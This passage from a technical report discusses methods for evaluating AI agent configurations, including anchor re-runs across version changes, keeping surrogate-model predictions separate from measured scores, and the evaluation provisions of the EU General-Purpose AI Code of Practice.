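Some changes to a system come without a new version number. Zhu and colleagues point out that a provider's content filter may reject a request before the model sees it, and an evaluator who records only final answers will count the rejection as the model's failure. Different inference engines, the programs that run a model's weights, can also produce different outputs from identical weights and inputs. Live search results change from day to day. Re-running a few configurations every month would help catch such changes.

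Zhu and colleagues recommend running a common set of "anchor" configurations under both the old and new versions, on the same tasks where possible, to connect results from before and after a change. If four anchors rise by 3, 4, 4 and 5 points, the company can add about 4 points to its older results, or preferably make the equivalent adjustment in log-odds. If they change by −2, +3, +6 and +9, the average is also 4, but a common adjustment would be wrong for most configurations. With 500 tasks and the variance assumed above, each change has a standard error of about 1.9 points from chance alone, so the first set is consistent with a uniform shift and the second probably isn't. The anchors should cover the whole range of scores. If the company picks only its best performers, their scores will tend to fall on the second run even when nothing has changed.

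Refitting a surrogate also makes earlier checks obsolete. The two surrogates with similar audits and opposite results came from the same method, so a good record for one surrogate does not show that the next is safe. Ma and Zhao tested this by using surrogates fitted for one image dataset to choose designs for two others. In all 24 cases, a new audit gave a limit that held. Each new audit used 120 tests, as many as the original.

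The company must not enter predictions into its table of results as if they were measurements. If it did, the next surrogate would learn partly from the previous one's errors, and its agreement with the table would look like confirmation. Ma and Zhao construct an example in which this process always certifies the wrong candidate, without any direct tests.

### Separating predictions from measurements in a report

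Zhu and colleagues ask evaluators to declare a "candidate boundary" and a "condition policy" before comparing scores. The candidate boundary defines what is being compared, such as a model alone or a complete agent. The condition policy specifies whether everything outside that boundary stays fixed, is matched between candidates, or varies over a declared set. Reports should also give the budgets, retry rules, scoring method and uncertainty, along with the versions of the benchmark, scaffold, environment, grader and model interface.

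A reader of a surrogate's results needs more information, because a predicted 72% and a measured 72% look identical in a table. For the company's first choice, the additional entries might be:

| | Prediction | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 72% | 61% |
| Basis | Additive surrogate fitted to 200 direct tests | 500 tasks, one attempt each |
| Uncertainty | Typical error of 5 points on hidden new combinations | Standard error of 2.2 points |
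| Selection | Highest of 11,520 predictions | Tested after the choice |

The report should also give the date of the last refit and identify any component that had no direct tests. Zhu and colleagues suggest reporting robustness as the range of scores across the declared conditions. If the lowest score is a prediction, the report should say so, because nobody has confirmed the worst case.

### The EU Code of Practice

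The European Commission released its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on severe risks, which applies to developers of the most advanced models. The drafters assumed this part would cover about 5 to 15 companies, so most businesses that deploy agents fall outside it.

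Developers who sign the Code commit to evaluations that match a model's expected context of use, for example with equivalent scaffolding or tool access. That context includes integrations they plan or are considering, and known uses of similar models if they cannot rule out the same use of their own. They also commit to lighter evaluations at chosen trigger points, which may depend on time, user access, computing budget or what the model can access. These commitments support testing across configurations but do not require testing every combination.

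The Code also lets developers rely on results from another model, under strict conditions. The reference model must normally have passed the full risk assessment, although models released before the Code can also qualify. The developer must know the reference model in detail and must not foresee the new model causing harm in a materially different way. The new model's scores on relevant benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible or harmless differences. If these conditions are met, the developer is exempt from some duties for the new model, including independent external evaluation. If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the skipped steps.

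The developer must run the benchmarks for this comparison, so a surrogate's predicted scores would not meet the condition. A surrogate could still help the developer decide which configurations to evaluate first. When developers judge whether a risk is acceptable, they must add a safety margin that reflects how accurate similar assessments have been, so the surrogate's past errors would also be relevant. Developers must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which their safety justification would no longer hold. If the justification relies partly on predictions, those conditions would include the changes that trigger a refit.
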